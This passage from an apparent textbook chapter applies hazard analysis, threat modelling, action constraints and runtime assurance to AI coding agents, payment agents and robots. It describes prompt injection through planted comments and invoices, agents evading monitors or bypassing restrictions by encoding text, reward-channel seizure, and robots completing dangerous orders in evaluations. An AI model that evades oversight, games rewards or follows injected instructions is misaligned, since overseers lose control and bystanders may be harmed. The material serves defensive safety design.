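Suppose a software company wants to give a coding agent access to its source code repositories. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to such an agent at a generic AI developer, and the company can do a smaller version of the same analysis.

Its analyst starts with the losses, the outcomes that the company refuses to accept. Two of them are the theft of proprietary information and the loss of human control over the codebase. She then lists the hazards that could lead to them:

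- Code written by the agent enters the product without an effective independent check.
- The agent acts faster than people can notice and intervene.
- The agent influences the tests and monitoring that people use to judge it.

"The monitor has crashed" doesn't belong on this list, because a crash is only one cause of the agent outrunning its supervisors. If she listed the crash now, she might overlook a monitor that works perfectly but is too slow. Leveson and Thomas also warn against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the analyst's job is to specify what would make the system unsafe.

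She inverts each hazard to get a constraint. From the second hazard, she gets the constraint that people must be able to detect and stop a harmful action before it takes effect. She adds another constraint in case that one is broken. If the agent acts faster than its supervisors can follow, the system must detect this and either slow the agent down or hold back its output. Neither constraint specifies a solution, because choosing one this early could rule out better ones.

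### The control structure

Next, she draws the control structure, a diagram of the commands that people and systems can send down and the feedback that comes back up. The engineer sets the agent's tasks and permissions and can stop it. The safety team receives alerts from an automated monitor and can also stop the agent. The agent writes code and runs commands, and the codebase sits at the bottom.

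Every controller, human or computer, relies on assumptions about the thing it controls, which STPA calls a process model. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) traces the Mars accident through a control loop. The computer received a false touchdown signal as feedback, its process model then placed the lander on the ground, and it sent a command that would have been correct if the lander had touched down. An engineer can likewise give the wrong command if they believe the agent has finished when it is still running in the background.

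An arrow from the engineer to the agent means only that the engineer has a way to send a stop command. Leveson and Thomas emphasise that a control structure does not assume obedience, because STPA is meant to uncover what happens when a command does not reach its target or has no effect. This makes the method easier to apply to a machine that makes plans and might not obey.

Sometimes the drawing alone shows a flaw. Here, the safety team can stop the agent, but no arrow runs from the team to the codebase. If an alert arrives after the agent has submitted its code, the team knows about the problem but can't keep the code out of the product.

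### Unsafe control actions

The analyst now takes each command in the diagram and considers four ways in which it could lead to a hazard.

| Kind | Example for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Not given | The safety team doesn't stop an agent that is producing harmful code |
| Wrongly given | An engineer stops an agent that has deleted an old database table and not yet written the new one |
| Badly timed | The safety team stops the agent after its code has reached customers |
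| Applied too long or too briefly | An engineer leaves the agent's write access in place after the task has ended |

Stopping a machine can cause harm, which is easy to forget when the stop is the main safeguard. Carlucci and colleagues found unsafe versions of all seven commands they examined, but none that were unsafe because they lasted too long or too briefly. A stop command is instantaneous, so it can't fail in that way. But write access lasts until somebody withdraws it, and an analyst who treats it as a continuing command will find the last example in the table.

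### From causes to requirements

The last step is to explain what could cause each unsafe action. Thomas groups the possible causes into four classes, which the late stop illustrates. The safety team might have accurate information but still act late, for instance because it needs a manager's approval or because everyone assumes somebody else is dealing with the alert. The information might be late or buried among hundreds of routine alerts. The stop command might go to the wrong copy of the agent, or work only if the agent cooperates. Or the agent might stop as instructed while programs it started keep running, or after an automated pipeline has picked up its code.

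The timing is a version of the calculation for the castings arm. The safety team can prevent harm only if

$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{stop}} < T_{\text{harm}},$$

where $T_{\text{harm}}$ is the time from the agent's action to its effect. Carlucci and colleagues cite a published account by OpenAI that gives a 30-minute delay before its monitor's review. If the team takes 10 minutes to decide and 1 minute to send the command, the left side comes to 41 minutes. A company that releases new code within 15 minutes would have harmful code in its product for 26 minutes before anybody stopped the agent. The real delay could be much longer, because OpenAI and Anthropic both describe monitors that review a session after it ends, and some sessions last all day.

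The company can't make its reviewers much faster, but it can increase $T_{\text{harm}}$ by making new code wait. This gives the first of three requirements:

1. No code written by an agent may enter the product until the monitor has scored the whole session that produced it and an engineer who did not set the task has approved it. If the score has not arrived, the code waits.
2. A stop command must end every program that the agent has started and cancel every credential it holds within 60 seconds, whether or not the agent responds.
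3. An agent's account must have no permission to change the monitoring rules, the activity logs, or the tests that decide whether its code is accepted.

Each of these requirements can be tested with a yes-or-no result. The 60 seconds in the second requirement is a placeholder that the company still has to justify. Leveson and Thomas write "TBD" in such places, which lets designers agree on what to limit before they know the number. The third requirement has a drawback, because coding agents are good at writing tests. The agent may still propose tests, but a person has to decide whether to adopt them.

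### Two studies of loss of control

The requirements above concern a single company and its agent. Two groups have used STPA to study loss of control over AI more broadly.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) models one control loop, in which people supervise a system that contains an AI. It lists how an advanced AI could make each part of the loop go wrong, in a table of prompts for other analysts. The paper then applies the table to a hypothetical intelligence agency whose agent reads suspects' chats and flags bomb threats. Supervisors check samples of both flagged and unflagged chats. In one scenario, the supervisors miscalculate the error rate from their samples and leave a bad agent in service. In another, they add a keyword to the agent's instructions, which changes how it treats other messages and makes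 it worse at detecting threats.

Testing the model would not reveal many of the causes in the table, because they lie with the people around it. Supervisors may know they should switch a system off but be unwilling to because their organisation has come to depend on it. They may also relax a precaution after a year in which they avoided incidents more by luck than because the system was safe.

Barrett and colleagues left out malicious people, systems with several agents, and AI systems that modify their own training. They don't claim that their table is complete, and they didn't compare STPA with other methods. They leave open whether STPA would work for machines far more capable than people. They suggest that if no control structure could contain such a machine, trying to draw one might at least show designers that they shouldn't build the machine. Yampolskiy reached much the same conclusion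 about fully autonomous machines.

Carlucci and colleagues considered a whole organisation, a typical AI developer that they reconstructed from published safety policies, risk reports and laws. They assumed that it already had monitoring, code review and restricted access. They wanted to estimate probabilities but concluded that they couldn't, because no catastrophic loss of control has ever happened and there is no agreed way to break one down into steps. They used STPA and two related methods instead.

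They used the first of these, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, to look for gaps in the developer's stated plans. They found four responsibilities with no named owner, including incident reporting and the authority to pause or restrict a model. The published documents name someone who can allow a model's temporary use before an audit is complete, but no one who can cut back its use. The developer may have filled these gaps internally, so the finding covers only what outsiders can check.

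The STPA turned up late stops, overconfident reviewers and slow approvals. For the third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), they examined how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident even though every safeguard functions. They describe four patterns:

- Over several months, staff grant exceptions, delete alert rules that never fire, and leave review requirements unchanged while the amount of agent-written code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but all of them reduce the margin of safety.
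- A new model replaces the old one overnight, while the monitor is still tuned to the old one.
- Tests and documentation written by agents gradually become the standard against which reviewers judge the agents' later code.
- A reviewer reads the agent's explanation before its code and ends up checking whether the code matches the explanation. Even a careful reviewer can do this.

The third pattern shows a weakness in the company's requirements. An agent that can't change the acceptance tests can still propose new ones, and after a year of approvals it may have written most of the tests. Evaluating the model before release would not have revealed this weakness, because it comes from how the company uses the model.

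Nobody has yet confirmed that any of these problems occur at a real company. Carlucci and colleagues worked only from public documents, although FRAM is designed for observing how people actually work. They declined to rank the hazards because they had no data on how often the problems arise. A language model drafted about 250 scenarios for the STPA, and a second instance of the model sorted them into 35 types. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would probably have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. Their results are best used as a checklist by someone who works at a developer and has access to its incident records.

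The reliance on language models may well grow. Mylius (2025) described an earlier STPA of a coding agent in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. It found causes that less structured methods might miss, and Mylius suggested that language models could take over more of the work from human experts. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to tools that use language models for hazard analysis. The hazards it lists include an unlogged model call and a system description altered to steer the analysis.

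### Threat modelling

An analyst can record "somebody altered the description" as a cause without considering who would do it or whether they could. In threat modelling, she lists the possible attackers, the access each has and what each would gain, and then decides which of them the design must withstand.

For the coding agent, one attacker might be a criminal with no account at the company who wants customer data to sell. He publishes useful free software with instructions to the agent hidden in a comment, and waits for the agent to read it. This attack, called prompt injection, suggests that an agent shouldn't have access to customer data while it reads outside text. Another attacker might be an engineer who is about to join a competitor. She already has an account and could have the agent gather source code during an ordinary task, so the logs need to record whose request led to each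 action. A foreign intelligence service could afford to bribe an administrator, and might want access for years.

The company may decide that it can't afford to keep out the intelligence service. If so, it should say this openly, because its customers may have assumed otherwise. Carlucci and colleagues note that two of Anthropic's risk reports claim protection only against non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders.

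The control structure from STPA is useful here too. Thomas lists four things a controller needs and marks each as a potential target for an adversary: a suitable goal, a means of acting, a way to observe the system, and an accurate model of it. An attacker could change the agent's goal with a planted instruction, block the stop command, flood the safety team with false alarms so that it can't see the real one, or give the engineer a false picture of where the agent is running. All of these can also happen by accident, but an attacker can arrange for several to happen together at the worst moment.

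### Whether the machine itself is a threat

The company still has to decide whether the agent belongs on the list of attackers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *AI safety mindset*, argues that designers of highly capable AI should think much as security engineers do. A bridge engineer has to find one design $d$ that stands up. A cryptographer has to find one that survives every attack $a$ that an opponent can think of:

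$$\exists d\ \text{Stands}(d) \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \exists d\ \forall a\ \text{Survives}(d, a).$$

The second problem is harder to solve, and it's harder to know whether you have solved it. For example, a cipher that has survived a hundred attacks may still fail against the next one.

Yudkowsky thinks that capable AI is closer to the cryptographer's problem because the machine searches for the best way to reach its goal, which may be one that its designers never considered. His main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises a numerical reward. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined that people would train the agent to do what they wanted by controlling the reward. Nick Hay, one of Hutter's students, pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing the reward channel. AIXI would then be working as designed, since all it does is maximise reward.

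In another example, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI rewarded for finding better ways to compress its sensory data would do science and create art. Yudkowsky replies that it could earn far more reward by encrypting streams of zeros and then revealing the key. The encrypted data look random and can't be compressed until the key is revealed, after which they shrink to almost nothing. He suspects that Schmidhuber didn't search very hard for flaws in his idea, and recommends that designers presume each new scheme has failed until it survives a sustained attack by outsiders.

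He grants that the comparison is imperfect, because the AI won't be an adversary if everything goes right, though he considers this "a large 'if'".

The main objection, which the machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope raised against Yudkowsky in 2023, is that a trained model is not an adversary searching for flaws. Developers control the training that shapes a model's tendencies, so they have some say in whether there is an opponent at all, whereas a cipher's designer can't change a codebreaker's wish to read the messages. AIXI also seems a poor guide to trained models because it pursues reward by definition. Training uses reward to shape a network, and this alone doesn't show that the finished network will pursue reward or look for ways to seize it, even if it is capable of finding them.

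A company needs much more protection when something is searching for gaps in its defences. Suppose a monitor misses 1 per cent of the ways an agent could introduce a harmful change. An agent that picks one without regard to the monitor will get past it 1 per cent of the time. If the agent can compare 100 independent ways and predict which of them the monitor would miss, it will find at least one that works with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 per cent. With 300 ways, the probability is 95 per cent.

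Ordinary work can involve such a search. An agent told to get its code accepted may keep trying variations until the checks pass, and some may pass because the checks are flawed. The search can also happen during training, as it might with the robot arm and its scanner. Carlucci and colleagues cite a 2026 OpenAI report of internal agents trying to bypass restrictions, for instance by encoding text or splitting it into pieces. This suggests that agents will look for a way round an obstacle in the middle of a task. It is much weaker evidence that they would conceal a long-term aim from everyone who tests them. Pope's objection therefore seems a good reason not to presume that a model is hostile, but it doesn't seem to justify testing the model's safeguards only against random errors.

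The hazard analysis method FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so its results may not hold for an agent that adapts to evade its monitors. STPA, another hazard analysis method, does not have this restriction. One of the 35 types of scenario is that the agent detects a stop command and acts quickly before it takes effect. An analyst can include this scenario without deciding whether the agent means any harm.

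### What each side would build

Both sides could accept the company's three requirements but would test them differently. Engineers who see the agent as fallible software would test the stop command by issuing it at random moments during ordinary work and counting the programs left running. Engineers with a security mindset would also instruct the agent to keep running after the stop command, give it many attempts, and accept the safeguard only if every attempt failed.

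They would also disagree about adding more monitors. If two monitors each miss 10 per cent of harmful changes and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 1 per cent, so using many cheap, imperfect monitors looks attractive. An engineer who expects the agent to search would distrust that figure, because the agent only needs to find changes that both monitors miss. Carlucci and colleagues warn that a language model reviewing another one's code may share its blind spots, so the mistakes might not be independent even if the agent doesn't search. The engineer would rather rely on a simple rule that she can check completely, such as the missing permission in the third requirement.

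The two sides would also disagree about harmless anomalies. Yudkowsky praises the developers of OpenBSD, a highly secure operating system, for treating any crash as if it were a security flaw. By that standard, an agent that once wrote a file outside its own folder isn't ready for release, even if this caused no harm. Engineers on the other side would record the event, work out how often it happens, and perhaps spend the time on better training data.

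The security approach is expensive, and its advocates can struggle to say what evidence would satisfy them. The statistical approach is cheaper and gives a clear number, but that number could be far too low if the agent searches. Listing the agent as a threat seems worthwhile for this company. The three requirements already guard against ordinary accidents such as a frozen program or a late alert, so the listing adds little to the design, and most of the extra cost is in testing.

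## Limits on the actions a machine may take

A coding agent without permission to change its activity log can't change it, whatever it is trying to do, so withholding permissions is an attractive safeguard. But somebody has to decide which actions to forbid, and the same action can be useful or harmful depending on the circumstances. Deleting a file, for example, is routine when a backup exists but may be disastrous otherwise.

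*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a hypothetical softbot, a robot made only of software, that is ordered to bring disk use below 90 per cent. It succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had copied to tape. The title comes from Isaac Asimov's fiction, in which the First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. Weld and Etzioni agreed with Asimov that avoiding harm should rank above obeying orders. But a program can't apply a word as vague as "harm", so they proposed two narrower constraints that it could check.

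### Constraints for a planner

Both constraints apply to a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions $A_1, \dots, A_n$ that will achieve a goal $G$. Let $W_0$ describe the world at the start and $W_j$ describe it after action $A_j$. Let $C$ be a condition, such as "file $f$ is compressed", and let $\theta$ be a particular choice of file. The symbol $\models$ means that the description on its left guarantees the statement on its right.

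The plan satisfies dont-disturb($C$) if, for every $j$ from 1 to $n$ and every $\theta$,

$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } W_j \models C\theta.$$

In words, if the condition is true at the start, no action may make it false. The plan satisfies restore($C$) if, for every $\theta$,

$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } \big(W_n \models C\theta \ \text{ or } \ G \models \neg C\theta\big).$$

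Here the condition may be false for a while, but it must be true again at the end unless the goal requires it to be false.

The difference between a dont-disturb constraint and a restore constraint matters when an agent has to print a compressed file. A dont-disturb constraint on compression would forbid the agent to uncompress the file, while a restore constraint would let it uncompress the file, print it and compress it again.

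Weld and Etzioni reserve dont-disturb for conditions so hazardous that the agent should never cause them, even when ordered to. For example, it should refuse to free disk space if the only way is to delete valuable files. They use restore for tidiness, such as closing drawers and hanging up phones. If the agent can't carry out an order without leaving a file uncompressed, it obeys anyway, since the user presumably cares more about the order than about a tidy disk.

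Neither constraint makes the agent responsible for problems that existed before it started. If a constraint keeps a user's files private and one of them is already readable, the agent may leave it readable. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, so a company can keep adding them without any risk that they contradict each other. The more usual kind of constraint requires a condition to be true over some period, and no algorithm can always tell whether a set of those constraints is consistent.

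### How the planner saves the file

The constraint that protects the documents is

$$\text{dont-disturb}\big(\text{written.to.tape}(f) \lor \text{isa}(f, \text{file})\big),$$

which means that everything that was a file at the start must either still be one or be on tape. The planner considers deleting a document called paper.tex. Before it adds any action to its plan, it compares each effect of the action with each constraint and works out when the effect would break the constraint. Deletion makes "paper.tex is a file" false, so the constraint then depends entirely on the tape. The planner concludes that deletion is a violation if paper.tex is not on tape, and it tries four repairs:

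1. Disavow: if the effect was already true at the start, the action does no new damage and the planner can add it. This fails because paper.tex did exist at the start.
2. Confront: some effects occur only under certain conditions, and the planner can make sure that those conditions are false when the action runs. This fails too, because deletion removes the file unconditionally.
3. Evade: the planner can add steps so that the circumstances of the violation don't arise. It can copy paper.tex to tape first.
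4. Refuse: the planner drops the action and looks for another way to free the space.

Evasion works, so the agent archives the document and then deletes it.

Checking an action against a constraint takes little computation. The time grows in proportion to $ec$, where $e$ is the number of effects of the action and $c$ is the number of basic statements in the constraint once it is in a standard logical form. Checking an action with 20 effects against a constraint with 5 statements takes about 100 comparisons. The change in total planning time is harder to predict. Refusing actions leaves fewer plans to search, but the planner may have to search much further for a safe plan, and it may never halt if no safe plan exists.

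The planner adds clean-up steps only after it has a safe plan, and it abandons any that it can't achieve. This can leave an avoidable mess, because the planner may have already chosen an irreversible action when a reversible one would have worked equally well. Weld and Etzioni saw no such failures in the cases they investigated, and they suggest that most actions in software and in kitchens are reversible. This is less true of the work that companies now give to agents, which includes irreversible actions such as emailing customers.

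### What the planner has to know

Weld and Etzioni stated that their design assumes the agent starts with complete and correct information about the world, nothing else changes the world while it works, every action has predictable effects, and somebody has written down every fact that each action changes. The second assumption can fail on a shared computer, where a technician could erase the tape after the agent has copied the file and before it deletes the original. Weld and Etzioni offered the design to illustrate how such rules might work, and thought the most important remaining problem was to weaken the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

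The written list of effects is especially hard to provide for an agent that runs on a language model, because the agent can write and run a new program whose effects nobody has listed. The model learned from its training data that deletion destroys a file, but this knowledge isn't in a form that a checker can compare line by line with a constraint.

Designers have two main ways to manage without the list. They can check the agent's requests when they reach another system, such as a bank or a file server, or they can write rules in ordinary language and have a model judge whether an action would break them. Designers of software agents can make much use of the first approach, while designers of robots depend more on the second.

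### Permissions and their limits

The payment agent from the first section can't move money itself. It sends a request with an amount and an account number, and a separate program checks the request against the agent's permissions. That program never reads the agent's reasoning, so a persuasive but mistaken argument for a payment can't affect the check. The check also helps against prompt injection, because planted text may change what the agent tries to do but doesn't give its account any new permissions.

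The agent can still misuse the powers it has. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that an agent permitted to send email can also send confidential data in a plausible email. The permission covers every email, so a mechanism can catch this only if it tracks where each piece of data came from.

### Tracking where data came from

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a design for limiting the actions a machine may take. A privileged language model receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python, while a quarantined language model handles untrusted content. Each value in the plan carries a label that records its origin and who may access it. Before any tool runs, its policy function checks the labels.

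Suppose an employee asks the payment agent to pay this week's invoice from a paper supplier. The privileged model, which has not seen the invoice, plans to find it, extract the amount and the account number, and make the payment. The quarantined model then reads the invoice and returns the two numbers in a fixed format.

If somebody has planted an instruction in the invoice, the quarantined model may well follow it, but the design limits the consequences. An instruction to email the company's customer list to a stranger has no effect, because the plan contains no such step and an account number can't add one. An instruction to substitute a different account is more dangerous, since the plan does include a payment. But the label shows that the number came from an outside document, and the company can set a policy of accepting account numbers only from its own register of suppliers. The payment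 then fails the check, even though neither model detected the attack.

The safeguard makes the agent less useful. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completes 67 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents on everyday jobs and exposes them to prompt injection. An unprotected agent would also fail some of these tasks, but Tallam and Miller attribute many of the failures to CaMeL's strict default policy, which rejects any action whose inputs contain untrusted data, directly or indirectly. The policy on account numbers would have the same drawback if the paper supplier had really changed banks and printed the new number on its invoice. An order such as "do whatever my manager's email asks" is also awkward, because nobody can plan the steps before reading the email.

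Tallam and Miller propose relaxing the policy for actions with less at stake. An agent could list calendar events after a basic check, move a file to a shared folder after the user confirms it, and send money only after full checks and multi-factor approval. They say that such tiers preserve over 90 per cent of legitimate work while blocking every simulated attack. However, they cite a 2015 guide to access control, which is ten years older than CaMeL, so the figure is weak evidence of how the tiers would perform here. The idea still seems sensible, because a mistaken calendar listing does almost no harm, while a mistaken transfer may be irreversible.

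### Gaps in the labels

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so if an employee pastes text from a fraudulent message into a request, the attacker's words reach the privileged model with the employee's authority. CaMeL also does not inspect the agent's replies. A document summary could repeat a planted instruction, and an employee could follow it using their own permissions, which are probably much wider than the agent's.

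Tallam and Miller propose scanning requests and outputs for suspicious phrases and links. They also report that filters for known attack patterns block fewer than 30 per cent of new jailbreak strategies. It would be unwise to rely on these scans against an attacker who can rephrase, even though they also use other signals.

The policies are another weak point. Each tool needs its own policy function, and an organisation with hundreds of tools may have duplicated or inconsistent rules. If the function for a payment tool mistakenly accepts account numbers from any attachment, CaMeL will still enforce it. Tallam and Miller recommend keeping the rules in one central place, written in a policy language, so that people can test and audit them.

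Information can also leak without any labelled value leaving the system. Computer scientists define the property that would rule this out as noninterference. Let $P(x, s)$ be everything an outsider can observe when a program runs on public data $x$ and secret data $s$. Noninterference requires that

$$P(x, s_1) = P(x, s_2)$$

for every $x$ and every pair of secrets, apart from releases that the owner has approved. A program can violate this through the time it takes, the number of requests it makes, or the fact that it stops with an error. An error that occurs only when a secret meets some condition reveals one bit per run, so twenty well-chosen runs could reveal about a million possibilities' worth of information. Tallam and Miller want a machine-checked proof of noninterference for CaMeL. They would replace its Python with a simpler language, because features of Python such as exceptions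 make a proof difficult. Even then, the proof would cover only those observations that $P$ includes. If its authors left out running time, an outsider with a stopwatch could still learn something.

### Written rules for robots

A payment request has an amount and a destination that a program can compare with a policy. A robot may request to move its hand, which is harmless or dangerous depending on what the hand holds. Limits on force and speed will protect a worker from a blow, but they don't prevent a robot from mixing two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas.

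Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has therefore tried giving robots a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language for a model to apply. Sermanet and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, produced such lists automatically, along with a set of test questions called ASIMOV. They also automated amending the rules. The amendments could bring answers closer to the desired ones under both generated and human-written constitutions, and tended to make the rules more general. A general rule covers more of the situations its writer didn't foresee, but it also leaves more for the model to interpret. Weld and Etzioni had tried to avoid the need for interpretation by replacing "harm" with conditions that a program could check.

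The next version, ASIMOV-2.0, tests whether models recognise risks of injury, follow the limits of a particular robot body, and notice danger developing in a video. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying autonomous robots, every major model tested had a violation rate of at least 30 per cent when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together. Those models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which several newer generations have since replaced. The original paper, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), names ISO 13849-1 and its performance levels as a standard that AI systems should eventually meet.

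*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model made significant gains in following safety instructions and detecting people. The model plans a robot's tasks and hands the movements to another model. In the company's tests, it halted a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and let it resume once the area was clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether such a planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and requests human help when it is uncertain.

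Google DeepMind doesn't offer this judgement as a substitute for the safeguards on an industrial arm. Its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits using its robotics models for work where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the laboratory's semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none a perfect barrier alone. *ARC* adds that a good score on ASIMOV-Agentic doesn't settle what a specific robot may do at a specific site, a question the integrator of the castings arm also faced.

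### Refusing disguised orders

The latest benchmark in the series, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, came out on 10 November 2026. It contains hundreds of disguised unsafe orders set in dozens of scenes. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest language model, resisted 99.5 per cent of them, compared with 82 per cent for Gemini Robotics ER 2. These are Google's own figures, and no outside group has verified them.

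Whether 99.5 per cent is good enough depends on how often somebody sends a disguised order. A robot that received one an hour would obey one about every 200 hours. That is $5 \times 10^{-3}$ dangerous failures per hour, 50 times the maximum for level a, the weakest performance level. With one attempt a year, the rate would be about $6 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, within the band for level d. An attacker decides how often to attack and can repeat whatever worked, so a performance level would mean little here without a limit on attempts.

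Robots also accept undisguised dangerous orders. Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* describes RoboHarm, an evaluation in which models controlled a pair of real robot arms. Researchers gave each model five dangerous instructions 20 times each, and human reviewers judged the results.

| Model | Safety refusals | Completed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
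| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 60 | 38 |
| MolmoAct2 | 0 | 6 | 94 |

MolmoAct2 did the least harm, but it followed no safety rule. It cannot refuse in words, and it mostly failed at the task, so a count of completed harmful actions can make an incompetent model look safe. Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 20 requests to stab a baby doll but no requests in the other tasks, and it completed 16 of 20 attempts to heat a can of compressed air. It seems to have recognised an act that looked violent more readily than one with a dangerous physical result. But five tasks, each with a single wording, are too few to establish a pattern.

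A model can also respond differently to the same instruction in different tests. GPT-6 Astra refused to stab the doll in only one of 20 RoboHarm trials. In *Inspect Robots* (2026), which borrowed the instruction, Astra refused to mutilate the human-shaped object in most trials. The most likely explanation is a difference in the software or instructions around the model, though neither result identifies one. A company that relied on Astra's refusals would need to repeat the tests whenever it changed that software.

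A robot can create a hazard while following a harmless order. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao et al., 2026) tested six current models, including Gemini 4 Argon, and found serious risks in using such models to control robots. In one case, a robot controlled by GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. A model that resisted every disguised harmful order could still do this, because carrying milk is an ordinary request. *LEASH* adds three safety gates to the robot's software. The planner and all three gates use the same safety policy, which should prevent them from contradicting one another. Sharing one policy also creates a risk of common-cause failure, since a hazard that the policy omits could pass every gate.

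Better checks can stop attacks on a robot without making it refuse safe tasks. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) tested its planning method, RuleGraph, on a 70-case benchmark. No attack succeeded, and the robot completed every task. With RoboGuard, an existing safeguard, 10 per cent of the attacks succeeded and the robot completed 73 per cent of the tasks. In a separate test, the robot using RuleGraph completed all 40 safe instructions. These results are encouraging, but zero successes in 70 attempts is compatible with a true attack success rate of about 4 per cent, and an attacker who studied the method might succeed more often.

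### Whether a smarter machine can get round any rule

Yampolskiy and Fox rejected rules as a safeguard against machines smarter than people, and would expect all of these limits to fail eventually. They write that simple constraints have "no value" against such machines, that no set of rules can cover every situation, and that rules can interact to create loopholes.

Weld and Etzioni's planner is a concrete example of this worry that involves no superhuman intelligence. Its third repair, evasion, searches for a way around the constraint. Copying the document to tape is a workaround that the user would welcome. If the only available tape were one that technicians wipe every night, the planner would use it just as readily, because the constraint specifies tape but not how long the copy must last. A more capable planner would find more workarounds, both welcome and unwelcome, and would have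 only the wording of the constraint to tell them apart.

A rule that the machine interprets is even weaker. An agent told in ordinary language not to delete files without a backup may decide that a second copy on the same disk counts. It might do so by honest mistake or because that reading lets it finish the task. Either way, nothing else prevents the deletion. The objection seems right for rules of this kind, and the robot tests suggest that a model's judgement can fail long before the model is smarter than the people who wrote the rules.

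When a separate mechanism enforces a limit, for example by withholding the bank's credentials, greater intelligence does not by itself give an agent access. The limit's effectiveness depends on whether it restricts the harm itself or only one way of causing it. Suppose the bank rejects any payment above £10,000 that lacks a person's approval. The agent can still move £108,000 by making twelve payments of £9,000. It might do this without trying to cheat, because people often pay large bills in instalments and an agent might do the same after a rejection.

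Now suppose the bank also caps the agent's total payments at £50,000 a day. Over $k$ days, the agent can move at most

$$k \times £50{,}000.$$

A daily cap on payments limits how much an agent can steal each day, however intelligent it is, provided that every payment goes through the bank's check and the agent can't alter that check. The company can verify this limit without understanding how the agent plans. It is therefore too strong to say that such a cap has no value. It won't prevent theft, but it gives the company time to discover a theft while the losses are still affordable.

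Yampolskiy and Fox have a stronger case about harms that can't be added up like money. An agent with 20 permitted tools can combine them in $20^{10}$, or about ten trillion, different sequences of ten steps. A program that checks each request separately can't detect harm that arises from the sequence, and nobody could list the harmful sequences in advance. CaMeL's labels help when the danger lies in data passing from one step to another, but not when an agent with permission to edit a document replaces its contents with a blank page. A rule against deletion would also miss that. The company can withdraw tools until the remaining combinations are few enough to analyse, but the agent then can't do some tasks, which is also a drawback of CaMeL.

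The program that enforces the limits can also have bugs, and an agent that is good at finding bugs may find one. A policy engine with hundreds of functions gives the agent far more code to search than a daily cap, which needs little more than a running total.

A person who can approve exceptions may also weaken these limits. Tallam and Miller warn of prompt fatigue, in which people who receive too many security prompts approve them without reading. An agent that writes well adds to the problem because it can attach a convincing reason to each request. The bank's program ignores such reasons, but they may sway a tired employee. For large payments, the company's approval screen could show only the amount, the recipient and the origin of the account number, and add the agent's explanation after the employee has checked all three.

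## Taking over from a machine or stopping it

A daily cap on payments applies at all times, but many actions are dangerous only in certain situations. A delivery robot can safely accelerate in the middle of an empty warehouse, but the same command a metre from a wall could cause a crash. Engineers handle such cases with runtime assurance, in which a supervisor monitors an untrusted controller and overrides it before the machine crosses a safety limit.

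The untrusted controller can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, as his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The aircraft's collision-avoidance system predicted that it was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. The system needed only the aircraft's position and motion, and confirmation that its own manoeuvre would still work, so it could act without any information about why the pilot was diving.

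### A complex controller with a simple backup

The Simplex architecture applies the same idea to software. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, a 2025 paper on mobile robots, describes its three parts. A high-performance controller normally runs the machine. It may be a neural network and doesn't have to be verified. A high-assurance controller only has to keep the machine safe, so it can be simple enough to verify. A decision module checks each command from the high-performance controller, switches to the high-assurance controller if the command might lead to danger, and switches back when the machine is safe and stable.

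Deciding when to switch to the backup is most of the difficulty. A car two feet from a wall and heading for it at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything, but its brakes can no longer prevent a crash. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the states that break no safety rule from the smaller set of states in which the backup can keep the machine from ever breaking one. The decision module has to switch while the machine is still in the smaller set.

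Suppose the delivery robot is heading straight for a wall, and its backup controller simply brakes at $a = 2$ m/s². If the robot is $d$ metres from the wall, the highest speed from which it can still stop is

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{2ad}.$$

At 1 m, this gives 2 m/s. If the brakes take a time $T$ to respond, the speed formula for the castings arm applies, with a stationary wall in place of the walking worker:

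$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{(aT)^2 + 2ad} - aT.$$

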